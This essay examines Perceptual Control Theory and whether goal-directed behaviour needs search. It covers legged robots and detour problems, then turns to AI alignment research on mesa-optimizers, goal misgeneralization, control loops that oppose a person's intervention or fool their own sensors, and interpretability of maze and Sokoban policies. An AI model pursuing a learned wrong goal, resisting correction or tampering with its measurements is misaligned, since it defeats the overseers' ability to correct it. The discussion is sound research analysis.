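*Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) describes Archy, a simulated six-legged robot controlled by 24 loops in two layers. The 18 lower loops, three for each leg, control how fast the joints turn. The six upper loops control the body's height, heading, pitch and roll, and its forward and sideways position relative to the feet. Each upper loop sets targets for several joints through a table whose entries are all 1, 0 or −1. For example, if the body is too low, the height loop swings all six legs down and opens their elbows.

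When a simulated force pushes down on the robot Archy, its legs push back and its body stays where it is. If the user switches off the height loop, Archy drops to the ground. Archy can also keep its body steady after losing some of its legs, as long as it has enough left to balance on. It resists the push and copes with the lost legs without any model of its surroundings.

Walking also needs what Kennaway calls a "blind sequence of actions". At regular intervals, the program lifts the front legs, swings them forward and puts them down, then does the same with the middle and rear legs. Each time a pair of legs lands further forward, the centre of the footprint moves forward, leaving the body too far back. The loop for forward position corrects this by swinging all six legs backwards, which pushes the body forward. Walking is easier in the simulation than it would be for a real robot, because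 the legs have no mass and a lifted leg moves to its new position instantly.

To reach a landmark, Archy uses two more controllers, which sense the landmark's direction and distance and select whether to walk forwards, walk backwards, turn left, turn right or stop. With these, the robot can climb a short staircase and come down the other side, although nothing in it represents the stairs. An earlier version could not climb because its upper loops controlled pitch and roll relative to gravity, and the body has to tilt with the stairs. Kennaway solved this by measuring the tilt relative to the feet instead. So the robot climbs without planning because its designer found the right variables for it to control. If a wall too high to step over stood in front of the landmark, the same rules would keep selecting "forwards".

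Barter and Yin (2021), in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, went further by applying a control hierarchy to a physical robot with four legs and 12 joints. The loops they describe add up to 44, in four layers. The lowest 12 control the torque at each joint, and the next 12 control how fast each joint turns. Above them, 12 loops control the positions of the feet and six control the position and orientation of the trunk. The top two control the robot's direction and distance from a target.

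The robot walks at about 8 centimetres a second and is blind, so it estimates its position from its own movements. Barter and Yin tested it on loose rocks in 18 sessions with 54 targets, and on piles of rocks in 19 sessions with 46 targets. They report that it reliably reached a series of targets on this terrain. When they switched off the loop that controls pitch while the robot walked on the spot, its trunk gradually tilted. The trunk straightened when they switched the loop back on.

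The experimenter chose the targets and their order. Four "burst generators", one for each leg, produced the stepping rhythm by lifting the foot and then lowering it until a sensor detected the ground. Two diagonally opposite legs stepped together, and once both had landed, the other two began. This is more flexible than Archy's fixed timing, because each step lasts until the foot reaches the ground. But the alternation between pairs of legs was built in, so the loops did not have to discover it.

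Barter and Yin's robot uses trigonometry and the known lengths of its leg segments to work out where its feet are, and it adjusts its gains to its posture. By Kennaway's definition, that is a small model of its body, though not of the rocks. Barter and Yin nevertheless say that the robot needs no internal model and no explicit calculation of how its limbs move.

Barter and Yin also argue that their design copes better with unfamiliar terrain than reinforcement learning or model-based control, but they didn't run either on their robot. Their claim that learned policies are "open loop" is doubtful, since a policy that reads the robot's sensors at every step can respond to the results of its own actions. Lee and colleagues (2020), whom they cite, trained a policy in simulation that then controlled a physical robot as it walked over mud, snow and rubble, without further training. That policy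 did need extensive training in simulation, while Barter and Yin's robot needed none.

Walking without a plan is not unique to PCT either. Brooks (1989) produced it from a network of simple reflexes with little central control. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, explains that this work was a reaction against robots that repeatedly sensed, planned and acted, and that depended on accurate world models and responded slowly to change. Kennaway distinguishes the two designs by how their layers connect. In Brooks's design, a higher layer may override a lower layer's output, but in PCT it can only change the lower layer's targets.

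*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* (Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin, 2021) tested Powers's hierarchy on an arm with four degrees of freedom. The arm moved like a person's in several ways; for example, long reaches took about as long as short ones. This is weak evidence for the hierarchy, because even a single loop whose speed is proportional to its error takes the same time to cover 90 per cent of any distance.

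### Crowds without a choreographer

In 1992, Clark McPhail, Powers and Charles Tucker published simulations of people moving through a crowd. Each simulated person had loops for approaching a destination or another person and for avoiding collisions. No simulated person had a loop for controlling the crowd's shape, but when many approached the same person while keeping clear of one another, they formed arcs and rings.

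An observer might think a ring like this was formed by agreement. But Tucker, Schweingruber and McPhail (1999) report in *Simulating arcs and rings in gatherings* that the highly symmetrical ring their program produced corresponded only "remotely" to real crowds.

The pattern also doesn't require any individual to plan. Reaching a destination behind a long wall is harder, because the approach loop pulls the simulated person towards the wall while the avoidance loop pushes them back. If the two balance, the person stops.

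### A wall in the way

Suppose an agent moves on a grid, one square up, down, left or right at a time. It starts at (0,0) and its target is at (6,0), but a wall fills the squares at x = 3 from y = −3 to y = 3. A loop that only reduces the straight-line distance to the target takes the agent to (2,0), 4 units from the target, and stops there because every open square next to it is further away. The shortest route round the top of the wall from there passes through (2,4), which is 5.7 units from the target.

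Raising the gain doesn't help, because it only presses the agent harder against the wall. The remaining error could start reorganization, but that can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose random changes produce a rule that follows the wall for a few steps and then heads for the target again. If the rule follows the wall for only one to three steps, the agent returns to (2,0), and its average error is higher than if it had stood still. Powers's algorithm would abandon these changes before reaching the longer detours that work, unless a single change happened to be large enough to produce one.

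Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov published a better rule in 1987:

1. Head straight for the target.
2. On hitting an obstacle, store the current distance to the target, turn left and follow the obstacle's edge.
3. On reaching the straight line from start to target at a point closer than the stored distance, go back to step 1 if the way ahead is clear.
4. On returning to the point of collision without finding such a place, stop, because no route exists.

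| Steps taken | Position | Distance to target | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 6 | Heads for the target |
| 2 | (2,0) | 4 | Hits the wall and stores the distance 4 |
| 6 | (2,4) | 5.7 | Rounds the first corner |
| 8 | (4,4) | 4.5 | Rounds the second corner |
| 12 | (4,0) | 2 | Meets the line, closer than 4, and leaves the wall |
| 14 | (6,0) | 0 | Stops |

To follow the rule, the agent has to remember only the straight line, the stored distance, the point of collision and whether it is following a wall. If it forgot that it was following a wall, it would turn back at (2,1), because (2,0) is closer to the target. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that the rule finds the target among obstacles of any shape whenever a route exists.

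Most of this fits easily into PCT. An agent can follow a wall by controlling its distance from the wall, so the detour needs two loops and a higher system that switches between them. The agent never compares two routes, so this isn't search as defined earlier. If the wall extended up to y = 100, the agent would still turn left and take 208 steps, although turning right would take only 14.

But Lumelsky and Stepanov, not the agent, worked out the rule, and they did so in advance for every wall the agent might meet. Designers can use a simpler rule when the obstacles are small. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes the robot "tortoises" that Gray Walter built in the 1940s, which steered towards a light. When a tortoise's shell hit something, a switch made it back up and turn away. This would get it past a chair leg, but is not guaranteed to get it past a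 long wall.

Such rules differ little from search. In another of Lumelsky and Stepanov's algorithms, the agent walks all the way round the obstacle, stores the point nearest to the target, then goes back to that point and leaves from there. The agent is searching by walking, because it compares many places by their distance from the target and chooses the nearest.

### Sequences and programs

In PCT, two of Powers's eleven levels handle switching between loops. One controls sequences, which have a fixed order, and the other controls programs, which contain choices that depend on what happens. A system at either level would perceive whether its sequence or program was going as it should, and would correct errors by changing the targets of lower levels.

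George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a similar model in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Its basic unit is test, operate, test, exit, or TOTE. A person hammering a nail tests whether it sticks up, hits it if it does, tests again, and moves on once the nail is flush. A unit can contain other units. Hitting the nail, for example, consists of one unit for raising the hammer and another for bringing it down.

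A TOTE unit and a PCT loop both compare the current state with a standard and act on the difference. TOTE units run one at a time, and each stops when its test succeeds, whereas PCT loops all run continuously and at the same time. If someone bumps a driver's arm after the car has reached the middle of the lane, the lane-keeping loop is still running and can correct the car's position, while a TOTE unit would have to start again. Barter and Yin's burst generators are closer to TOTE units because each one stops when the foot touches the ground, though the loops beneath them keep running.

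Layered control loops can put some subgoals in order without a program. Suppose an error in "the door is open" sets a target for "the key is in my hand", and an error in that sets a target for "I am next to the key". Someone who already has the key goes straight to the door, and someone who drops it on the way picks it up again. This is more flexible than a fixed sequence because each step occurs only when there is an error to correct.

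The method fails when achieving one subgoal interferes with another. Suppose a painter has to paint a ceiling and a ladder, and needs the ladder to reach the ceiling. Both jobs start with an error, and neither error shows which job should come first. If the painter starts with the ladder, it will be too wet to climb. The painter could learn a program that puts the ceiling first, but only from experience or by thinking about the consequences. Powers's program level explains how a person might carry out a plan and keep to it, but explains much less about how the person comes up with one.

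### Is imagination a form of search?

In PCT, people can try things out without acting by using the imagination mode mentioned earlier. Normally, a higher loop's output becomes a lower loop's target. In imagination mode, the output goes straight back up as if it were the lower loop's perception, through what Powers called the imagination connection. In the tray example, the hands normally have to move to 6 and 4 before the higher loops perceive those heights. With the imagination connection, the higher loops perceive 6 and 4 immediately while the hands stay still, and they can still settle on heights that would satisfy them both.

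The weakness of this short circuit is that every imagined action succeeds. If the second hand is stuck at 3, the imagined hand still goes to 4. In the detour example, an agent at (2,0) that imagines being at (3,0) would perceive itself at (3,0), inside the wall. For imagination to be useful there, the agent must imagine stepping forward and still perceive itself at (2,0). It could get this result from a memory of what happened last time, but a memory that returns the likely result of an action is a small world model.

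Moore would add such a model to PCT. He argues that supporters of the theory have treated perception as a fairly simple series of transformations and overlooked generative models, which can produce the sensations that a given situation would cause. His proposal is about communication, especially speech, but the imagining agent could also use a generative model to anticipate the wall.

A defender of PCT can say that imagination is still control and not search. The loops in the tray example find 6 and 4 without comparing alternatives, in imagination just as in action. A person who imagines a single route home doesn't compare alternatives either.

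This describes a single run well. But suppose a person at the wall imagines going left, finds that the way is long, imagines going right, finds that it is shorter, and goes right. That is a search by the definition given earlier. It would still be a search if the person only tried options until one left no error, because taking the first acceptable option is a simple kind of search that many computer programs use.

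So imagination in PCT can be part of a search, but it is not always. A search also needs something to propose alternatives, a way to remember how earlier ones turned out, and a rule for when to stop. Vancouver's models of people with several goals had to add this kind of comparison to the loops. PCT allows such additions, but the basic loop and hierarchy do not include them.

### When a mistake is permanent

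Feedback corrects errors after they appear, so it is little use against irreversible mistakes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A box against a wall can slide along it but can never move away from it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out.

Suppose a room has four rows, numbered 0 at the bottom to 3 at the top, with walls all round. A box stands at (3,2), its goal is at (5,2), and a pillar blocks (4,2). To get the box round the pillar, the player can push it up to (3,3) or down to (3,1). Both squares are 2.2 units from the goal, so a loop that senses only distance gets the same reading for each. If the player pushes the box down, they can then push it right to (5,1) and up onto its goal. If they push it up, it is stuck in the top row for good. The rule that solved the detour would push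 it up, because turning left means going up for a box heading right.

A designer can prevent this mistake by adding a loop that keeps boxes away from walls unless the goal is also beside the wall. Loops are good at avoiding dangers they can sense approaching. A walker stays back from a cliff by controlling the distance to the edge, and Powers's missing higher system would have switched off the balancing loops before the rod leaned too far.

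In harder Sokoban puzzles, however, a box in the middle of the floor may be stuck because of where several other boxes are, or because the player will need to get past it twenty moves later. Computer scientists have proved that deciding whether a puzzle of any size has a solution is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every problem in that class. A few loops are therefore very unlikely to be able to replace search in every puzzle. A system without search could still solve many particular puzzles if its designer or long training had already built in suitable rules, as researchers have found with networks trained on Sokoban and chess.

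### Detours in animals

Some animals fail at detours in much the way a distance loop would. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Wolfgang Köhler described hens that kept running up against a fence with food behind it. He also described a dog that ran round a fence at once, but stood pushing its nose against the fence when he dropped the food just beyond it, directly in front of the dog.

The geometry may explain why near food is harder to reach. If an animal at the fence has to walk 5 metres sideways to get to the end, food 10 metres beyond the fence is then 11.2 metres away, an increase of 12 per cent. Food half a metre beyond the fence is then about 5 metres away, ten times as far as at the start. An animal that doesn't plan but tolerates a small rise in error could therefore make the first detour but not the second.

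Other detours are harder to explain this way. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik trained rats on a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the researchers blocked that stretch, most of the rats turned back and took the long path without trying the medium one. Rats with a fixed order of preferences should have tried the medium path next. The result suggests that Tolman and Honzik's rats could combine what they had learned separately about the paths. Later researchers had mixed success repeating the result.

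Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can choose a detour before they start. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let spiders see prey from a platform. To reach it, the spiders had to climb down, lose sight of it and choose between two routes, only one of which led to the prey. They chose the correct route more often than not. A loop that controls the visible distance to the prey has no perceptual signal once the prey is out of sight, so the spider needs at least a memory of where to go. But it may not need to imagine the journey. The spiders look over the routes before they leave, and they might trace the connected one with their eyes and remember where it begins.

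Rats at a fork also sometimes stop and look one way and then the other, which Tolman called vicarious trial and error. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* notes that he designed an imaginary robot, a "schematic sow-bug", to demonstrate this behavior. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported recordings from rats pausing like this. Neurons in the hippocampus that normally fire when a rat is in a particular place fired for places ahead of it, first along one arm of the maze and then the other.

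This looks like the part of a search that generates options. The recordings don't show whether the rat evaluates the two arms as it goes, or whether its choice depends on the result. An experimenter could test this by disrupting the activity at the fork, in a maze the rat could not solve by habit.

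## What a goal is in a trained policy that does not search

Some AI safety researchers ask whether neural networks compare options before they act, a question that the recordings from rats at a fork leave open for rats. The question matters to these researchers because the best-known definition of a network with a goal of its own requires search.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Training fits the definition because it searches through possible network weights. If training produces a network that also searches this way, the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one its programmers trained it on.

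For example, an agent might learn to walk to the door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to a door or to a red object. If it went to a red object, it would still be navigating competently, but to a target nobody intended.

The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected. They include humans, though it isn't obvious that any part of the brain explicitly represents an objective.

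The definition also leaves out the driver's lane-keeping loop, Barter and Yin's robot, and the agent that uses Lumelsky and Stepanov's rule to get round any wall. But the problem with the red doors doesn't depend on search, because a network that turned towards the largest red patch in view and walked forward would also end up at the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. One of them later argued, with low confidence, for requiring search because a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective in a very different situation, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. He would have preferred a definition based on behaviour, since behaviour causes the harm, but the group had not managed to find one. Such a definition is difficult because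 one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some objective, so that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski responded that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process can try any of its options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice has to be right. For example, a program that scores thousands of wing shapes and prints the best one is a selection process. A control process follows a single path through the world and can't go back, and each step affects both the result and the remaining options.

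Demski compares five cases:

- A bottle cap does its job well but has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store their target, but Demski points out that a more complicated system of this kind might not store it in any one place.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, with no apparent target stored anywhere.
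- A guided missile may use a simple world model to keep track of its target, but probably works out its course from formulas. If so, it has an objective and a model but does not search. (Demski says he is unsure how real missiles work.)
- A chess program is a controller in that it plays one game and every move counts. But it chooses each move by selection, comparing many possible moves first.

Only the chess program clearly meets the 2019 definition. Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that point.

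He also suggests that a search turns into control as each option takes more effort to check. One commenter called this backwards, arguing that people search only when they can't use control theory. For example, heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't require trying out patterns of switching the heater on and off, because it's best to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski replied that search works best when the situation is well understood, as in chess, where all the rules are known.

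A feedback loop can heat the hot tub without search because a thermometer shows whether the water is getting closer to its target temperature. A chess player knows all the rules but has no equally reliable signal of whether a move brings checkmate closer, so knowing how the world works is not always enough to replace search with a loop.

On the other hand, a search inside a model can only be as good as the model. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* makes a similar distinction with a pile of rocks. Comparing the rocks on a balance depends only on the balance, while weighing them and searching a spreadsheet of the weights can also go wrong if someone mistypes a number or picks up the wrong rock at the end. Feedback controllers often work well even when the engineer's model of the system is slightly wrong.

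### Where search shades into memory

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski applies the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher pursues its objective with an internal search, like the mesa-optimizer described in 2019. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, follows thermostat-like rules or has memorized what to do. Demski argues that equally effective systems are equally worrying.

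He also doubts that there is a clear line between search and everything else. Suppose a missile flies at 600 metres per second, and its target is crossing the line of sight at a right angle at 300. To hit the target, the missile must aim ahead of it by an angle θ such that

600 sin θ = 300

which makes θ 30 degrees. One program could simulate every angle from 0 to 90 degrees and keep the one that passes closest to the target. Another could start with a guess and improve it in a few steps. A third could calculate the angle directly from the two speeds, and a fourth could look it up in a table. They would all aim the missile at 30 degrees. The program that simulates every angle is searching and the one with the table is not, but it's hard to say exactly where search ends.

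The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the definition of a mesa-controller includes any highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are completely short-sighted. A program that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards may give bad answers, but it is not steering the world toward any outcome. Demski had not settled on an exact definition of short-sightedness.

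Demski suggests that the critical distinction may instead be whether a system keeps its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world. The missile program with the formula does this, so its knowledge of how missiles and targets move would work equally well for a different target. A network that had memorized a separate response to each situation would have no separate goal to change.

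This separation could explain how a network becomes good at pursuing the wrong goal. If training leaves a network with one bad habit, there is little reason to expect its other habits to push in the same direction. But if the network has compressed its habits into a single represented goal, and that goal is wrong, it will use everything it has learned about the world to pursue it. Further training might then improve its score by teaching it more about the world instead of correcting its goal.

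A commenter replied that a single value could be spread across interlocking heuristics that together had the same effect. Such a network could be consistently misdirected without representing its goal anywhere. Demski does not think his argument is strong enough to stop worrying about mesa-controllers in general.

By this criterion, even the simplest loop in PCT has a goal. In o = G(r − p), the reference value r specifies the goal. The gain G contains the loop's limited information about the world, which is the direction to push and roughly how hard. A higher loop can change r without changing G.

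### Three meanings of "goal"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "goal" for three different things:

1. A ranking objective is a score by which a system compares options.
2. A stored reference value is an internal quantity that sets the level at which the system keeps some perception, and that something else can change.
3. A defended variable is one that the system protects against disturbances, even if no single part encodes its target.

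A room with a separate heater and cooler shows how a system can defend a variable without storing its target. Suppose that at T degrees, the heater supplies 2(30 − T) units of heat and the cooler removes 3(T − 10). The two are equal at 18 degrees. If an appliance adds 10 units of heat, the room settles at 20 degrees instead of getting steadily hotter. Neither machine has a target of 18, since the heater's target is 30 and the cooler's is 10. Powers and colleagues call the 18 a virtual reference signal.

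Detecting each kind of goal requires a different intervention. The test for the controlled variable can detect a defended variable. To detect a stored reference value, an experimenter changes the suspected quantity inside the system. If that quantity is the reference value, the variable should move to the level that the new value specifies, and the system should defend it there as well as before. In the room with two machines, raising the heater's target from 30 to 35 degrees moves the resting temperature from 18 to 20, and the room resists disturbances as well as before. But the temperature rises by 2 degrees rather than 5 because it also depends on the cooler's target, so neither target alone specifies the resting temperature.

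An experimenter can detect a ranking objective by changing the scores but not the options. For example, reversing the sign of a chess program's evaluations should make it choose the moves it previously scored lowest.

Demski's cases then look like this:

| Case | Ranking objective | Stored reference value | Defended variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | The set temperature | The temperature at its sensor |
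| Plant | No | None apparent | The direction of its shoots, among others |
| Guided missile | No, if it uses formulas | Its required course | Its course towards the target |
| Chess program | Its evaluation of positions | No | Its winning position, against the opponent's moves |

The bottle cap fails even the test for a defended variable. It keeps water in a tipped bottle, but only as one would predict from its strength and fit, and if it cracks, nothing acts to stop the leak. A plant passes because, when someone turns its pot, its shoots bend back towards the light as they grow.

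Demski thought it might be possible to invent a measure of "control power" that would be very low for bottle caps and high for thermostat-like systems. Powers's stability factor already does something like this for a single variable. But no measure of this kind can distinguish a thermostat from the room with two machines. A researcher who has only watched a trained network resist disturbances knows that it keeps a variable near some level, but not whether a single quantity inside the network sets that level.

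### Maximizers, satisficers and controllers

A system's goal also affects when it stops. Consider a machine that can heat or cool a room by up to 30 degrees. If u is its setting, from −30 to 30, and T₀ is the temperature the room would have without it, then the room's temperature is x = T₀ + u. The machine could choose u in three ways.

A maximizer picks the setting with the highest result:

u = argmax x(u)

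A satisficer accepts any setting whose result reaches a threshold m:

x(u) ≥ m

A controller acts in proportion to its error:

u = G(r − x)

Suppose m and r are both 20 and G is 9. The satisficer starts at zero and tries stronger settings in steps of 5.

| Temperature without the machine | Maximizer | Satisficer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | u = 30, x = 40 | u = 10, x = 20 | u = 9, x = 19 |
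| 25 | u = 30, x = 55 | u = 0, x = 25 | u = −4.5, x = 20.5 |

The maximizer always runs at full power. The satisficer leaves a room at 25 degrees alone because it is warm enough, whereas the controller cools it. How much the satisficer heats a room also depends on the order in which it tries its settings. If it began with the strongest, it would heat a 10-degree room to 40 degrees and stop there, since 40 meets its minimum of 20.

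The maximizer and the satisficer both need to predict the result of a setting before choosing it, while the controller only needs to measure the present temperature. But the controller stays moderate because its goal has a best level, not because it doesn't search. A maximizer that scored each setting by −(20 − x)², instead of by the amount of heat, would still search, but it would choose a setting of 10 in the cold room and −5 in the warm one, and keep both at exactly 20 degrees.

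### Are controllers safer?

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that goals like those of the body are safer than goals without a limit. Goals like the body's each have an optimal zone, so an AI system has less reason to take extreme action to push any one of them further. This is a good argument against giving a system an objective such as "as much heat as possible", and it applies to any system whose goals have a best level, whether or not it searches.

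Under a steady disturbance, a feedback loop can have almost no error and still produce a large output. In the steering example, a gain of 100 left an error of only 0.3, but the output was still 29.7, and it depended mainly on the target and the strength of the wind. The claim that feedback loops are safe because their output falls as their error falls is therefore true when nothing opposes the loop, but not under a steady disturbance.

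That matters if the disturbance is a person trying to intervene. Suppose someone opens a window because a room is too hot for them. The heating loop responds as it would to cold weather, by supplying more heat, and it needs no model of the person or plan to resist them to do so. It will stop opposing them only if its designer included a way to change the reference value or switch the loop off, and no other loop controls the position of that switch.

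An unreachable target also keeps a loop at full power, like the set speed of the cruise control on the steep hill. A very high target has much the same effect. A loop with a reference value of a million coins reduces its effort by only about 0.1 per cent between its tenth coin and its thousandth, so for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from a maximizer. Several moderate targets can also produce extreme effort if they conflict, as when two loops pull one hand hard in opposite directions.

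A loop can also reach its target without having the intended effect on the world. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and a candle keeps its sensor 8 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The room will settle at 12 degrees, because the sensor then reads 20 and the thermostat, like the cruise control with the faulty speedometer, has no error to correct.

An ordinary thermostat can't move a candle closer to its sensor. A system with more ways to act, and with a learning process that continues until the error is gone, might learn to warm the sensor because that is easier than warming the room. Animals have some protection against this in PCT, because reorganization also depends on intrinsic variables such as body temperature. A person who fooled the thermostat would still get cold and keep changing their behaviour until they warmed up. But this only moves the problem to the sensors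 for those variables, which drugs, for example, may be able to fool.

Search doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A planner with a good model of the room could predict that the candle would leave the room cold. It could reject that option if its objective was the room's temperature, but if its objective was the sensor's reading, the same model would help it find the candle sooner.

### From PCT to trained policies

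If PCT is right about animals, it might also say something about the goals of trained networks. The argument would go like this:

1. People and other animals pursue goals through layered feedback loops, in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones.
2. Such loops can produce flexible, goal-directed behaviour without search.
3. Training on reward favours policies that reach the rewarded outcome despite disturbances.
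4. Training produces such policies by forming layered loops with reference values.
5. A trained policy that does not search can therefore have goals, in the form of reference values that researchers could find and change.

The support for the first premise is incomplete. In *Living Control Systems*, Marken argues for it by comparing organisms to thermostats, since both achieve particular results despite unpredictable and often undetectable disturbances. This shows that organisms protect certain variables from disturbances, but not that they use stored reference values to do it. The evidence for layers of such values in the brain is still indirect.

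The second premise holds for steering, balancing and walking, but not in general for problems like Sokoban. The third is plausible if training includes enough disturbances. If every training run were identical, a network could do well by memorizing a fixed series of actions. This would be like replaying a driver's recorded muscle tensions, which in Powers's example would send the car off the road.

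The fourth premise is the weakest, because a policy can behave like a control loop without storing a reference value. A loop with a reference value of 20 and a gain of 100 follows the rule o = 100(20 − p), which is the same as

o = 2,000 − 100p

A network could learn this second form directly, with 2,000 as a constant and −100 as a weight. It would hold the same variable at the same level, but no quantity inside it would equal 20. Layers can disappear in the same way. The four loops that balanced a pole multiplied out to a weighted sum of four measurements, and training could find those weights without finding any loops. If the reward depends only on behaviour, both versions earn the same reward, though one may be easier to learn.

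PCT's own account of learning does not fill this gap either, because reorganization starts from an inherited basic structure of levels. The layers of an ordinary neural network are stages of calculation, and nothing about them makes a later layer set targets for an earlier one.

Some alignment researchers have made a similar leap about search, arguing that training would favour it because a short search procedure can replace a very long list of responses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that this reasoning is much weaker for modern networks, which use a fixed amount of computation and whose training does not strongly favour short programs. It concludes that search is less likely than commonly believed, but that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic environments. That uncertainty applies to layered loops too, so doubts about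 search are not evidence for PCT. Some networks also clearly do search when they have more computation available. For example, language models that reason at length before answering often write out several approaches and compare them.

Designers can build layers into a system instead of relying on training to produce them. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, describes a system in which one layer learns about the world and makes plans, while another monitors it and sends signals that change its goals. He thinks the human brain works roughly like this. In his example, when someone tastes a delicious new food, older parts of the brain signal the neocortex, which acquires the goal of eating that food again and may make elaborate plans to get it.

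In Byrnes's system, as in Powers's hierarchy, one layer sets another's goals while the system is running. But a lower loop in PCT can't resist a new reference value, because it doesn't perceive where the value comes from. The planning layer in Byrnes's system can foresee how its goals will change and act to prevent it, as people do when they avoid a drug for fear of becoming addicted. So a system's goals aren't necessarily easy to change just because one of its layers sets the goals of another.

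The fourth premise is more plausible for some kinds of training than for others. If the target is always 20, a network gains nothing by representing it separately. If the target varies between runs and the network receives it as an input, the rule becomes o = 100r − 100p, and the network can use the same weights for every target. Training with many targets, especially ones that change partway through a task, should therefore be more likely to produce something like a reference value. Finding such a value would be unsurprising in a network that receives its target as an input, so it would be more informative to find one in a network that has to infer its target. To test a suspected reference value, a researcher could change it from 20 to 25 and check whether the network brought the variable to 25 and kept it there despite disturbances.

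## Search and control found inside trained networks

Researchers can make edits of this kind in networks that solve mazes, push boxes and play chess, and the accounts of goal pursuit above predict different results. If a network steers by a single reference value, changing that value should send it to a new target without altering the rest of its behaviour. If it contains several competing loops, the change should redirect it only partly, because the other loops still influence its behaviour, and its target should vary with the situation. If it searches, its activations should represent possible futures that it compares and revises before it acts.

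The predictions overlap. A planner also has to store where it is going, so editing that signal would redirect a planner as well.

### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right. This is a real case of the problem with the red doors.

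The team examined about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them, and three distances predicted the outcome 82 per cent of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the outcome after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A feedback loop that steered more strongly towards the cheese when it was close in a straight line would depend on this distance, while a planner that compared route lengths would not use it, because it ignores the walls.

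A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

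A much smaller edit, raising one number in one channel out of 32,768 numbers in the layer, also often made the agent walk to the matching place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and averaged the probability of each step along the direct route to the edited place. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. If every step had that probability, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1.3 per cent of the time with one channel and 2.6 per cent with all 11, though it could still arrive after wandering. Real cheese in the same place attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must track cheese in other ways too. The edits worked worst for places far from the route to the top right corner.

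Mini and colleagues also measured how the layer's activity changes when cheese is present. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the agent there, while subtracting it did nothing. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time produced both effects.

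This evidence fits several competing loops better than a single reference value, but the edited number may not be a reference value at all. If the maze agent works like the tracking model, with itself as the cursor and the cheese as the target, then the 11 channels carry the target's position, which is part of the perception. Editing them would then make the network respond to cheese that is not there, much as a candle held near a thermostat makes it respond to warmth that is not in the room. Consistent with this, subtracting the cheese's contribution often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

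Changing the reference value would have a different effect. It might, for example, make the agent stop three squares short of the cheese, wherever the cheese was. In a layered system, though, a higher loop could turn the cheese's perceived position into a target position for a lower loop, so one channel might serve as both a perception and a reference value.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Each square in these mazes has only one direct route to it, so the agent has no routes to compare. Sokoban is a better place to look for search, because the player can push a box in many ways, some of them irreversible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it well by model-free reinforcement learning, giving it a reward but no simulator of the game or planning routine. The network's three layers run three times before every move and carry their activity over to the next.

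In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network of this kind plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these evaluations influence what it does.

The main tool was the probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations. For each square on the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable parameters and was given only the activations for that square, yet the probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself. The predictions for all the squares together form a map of what the network is about to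 do.

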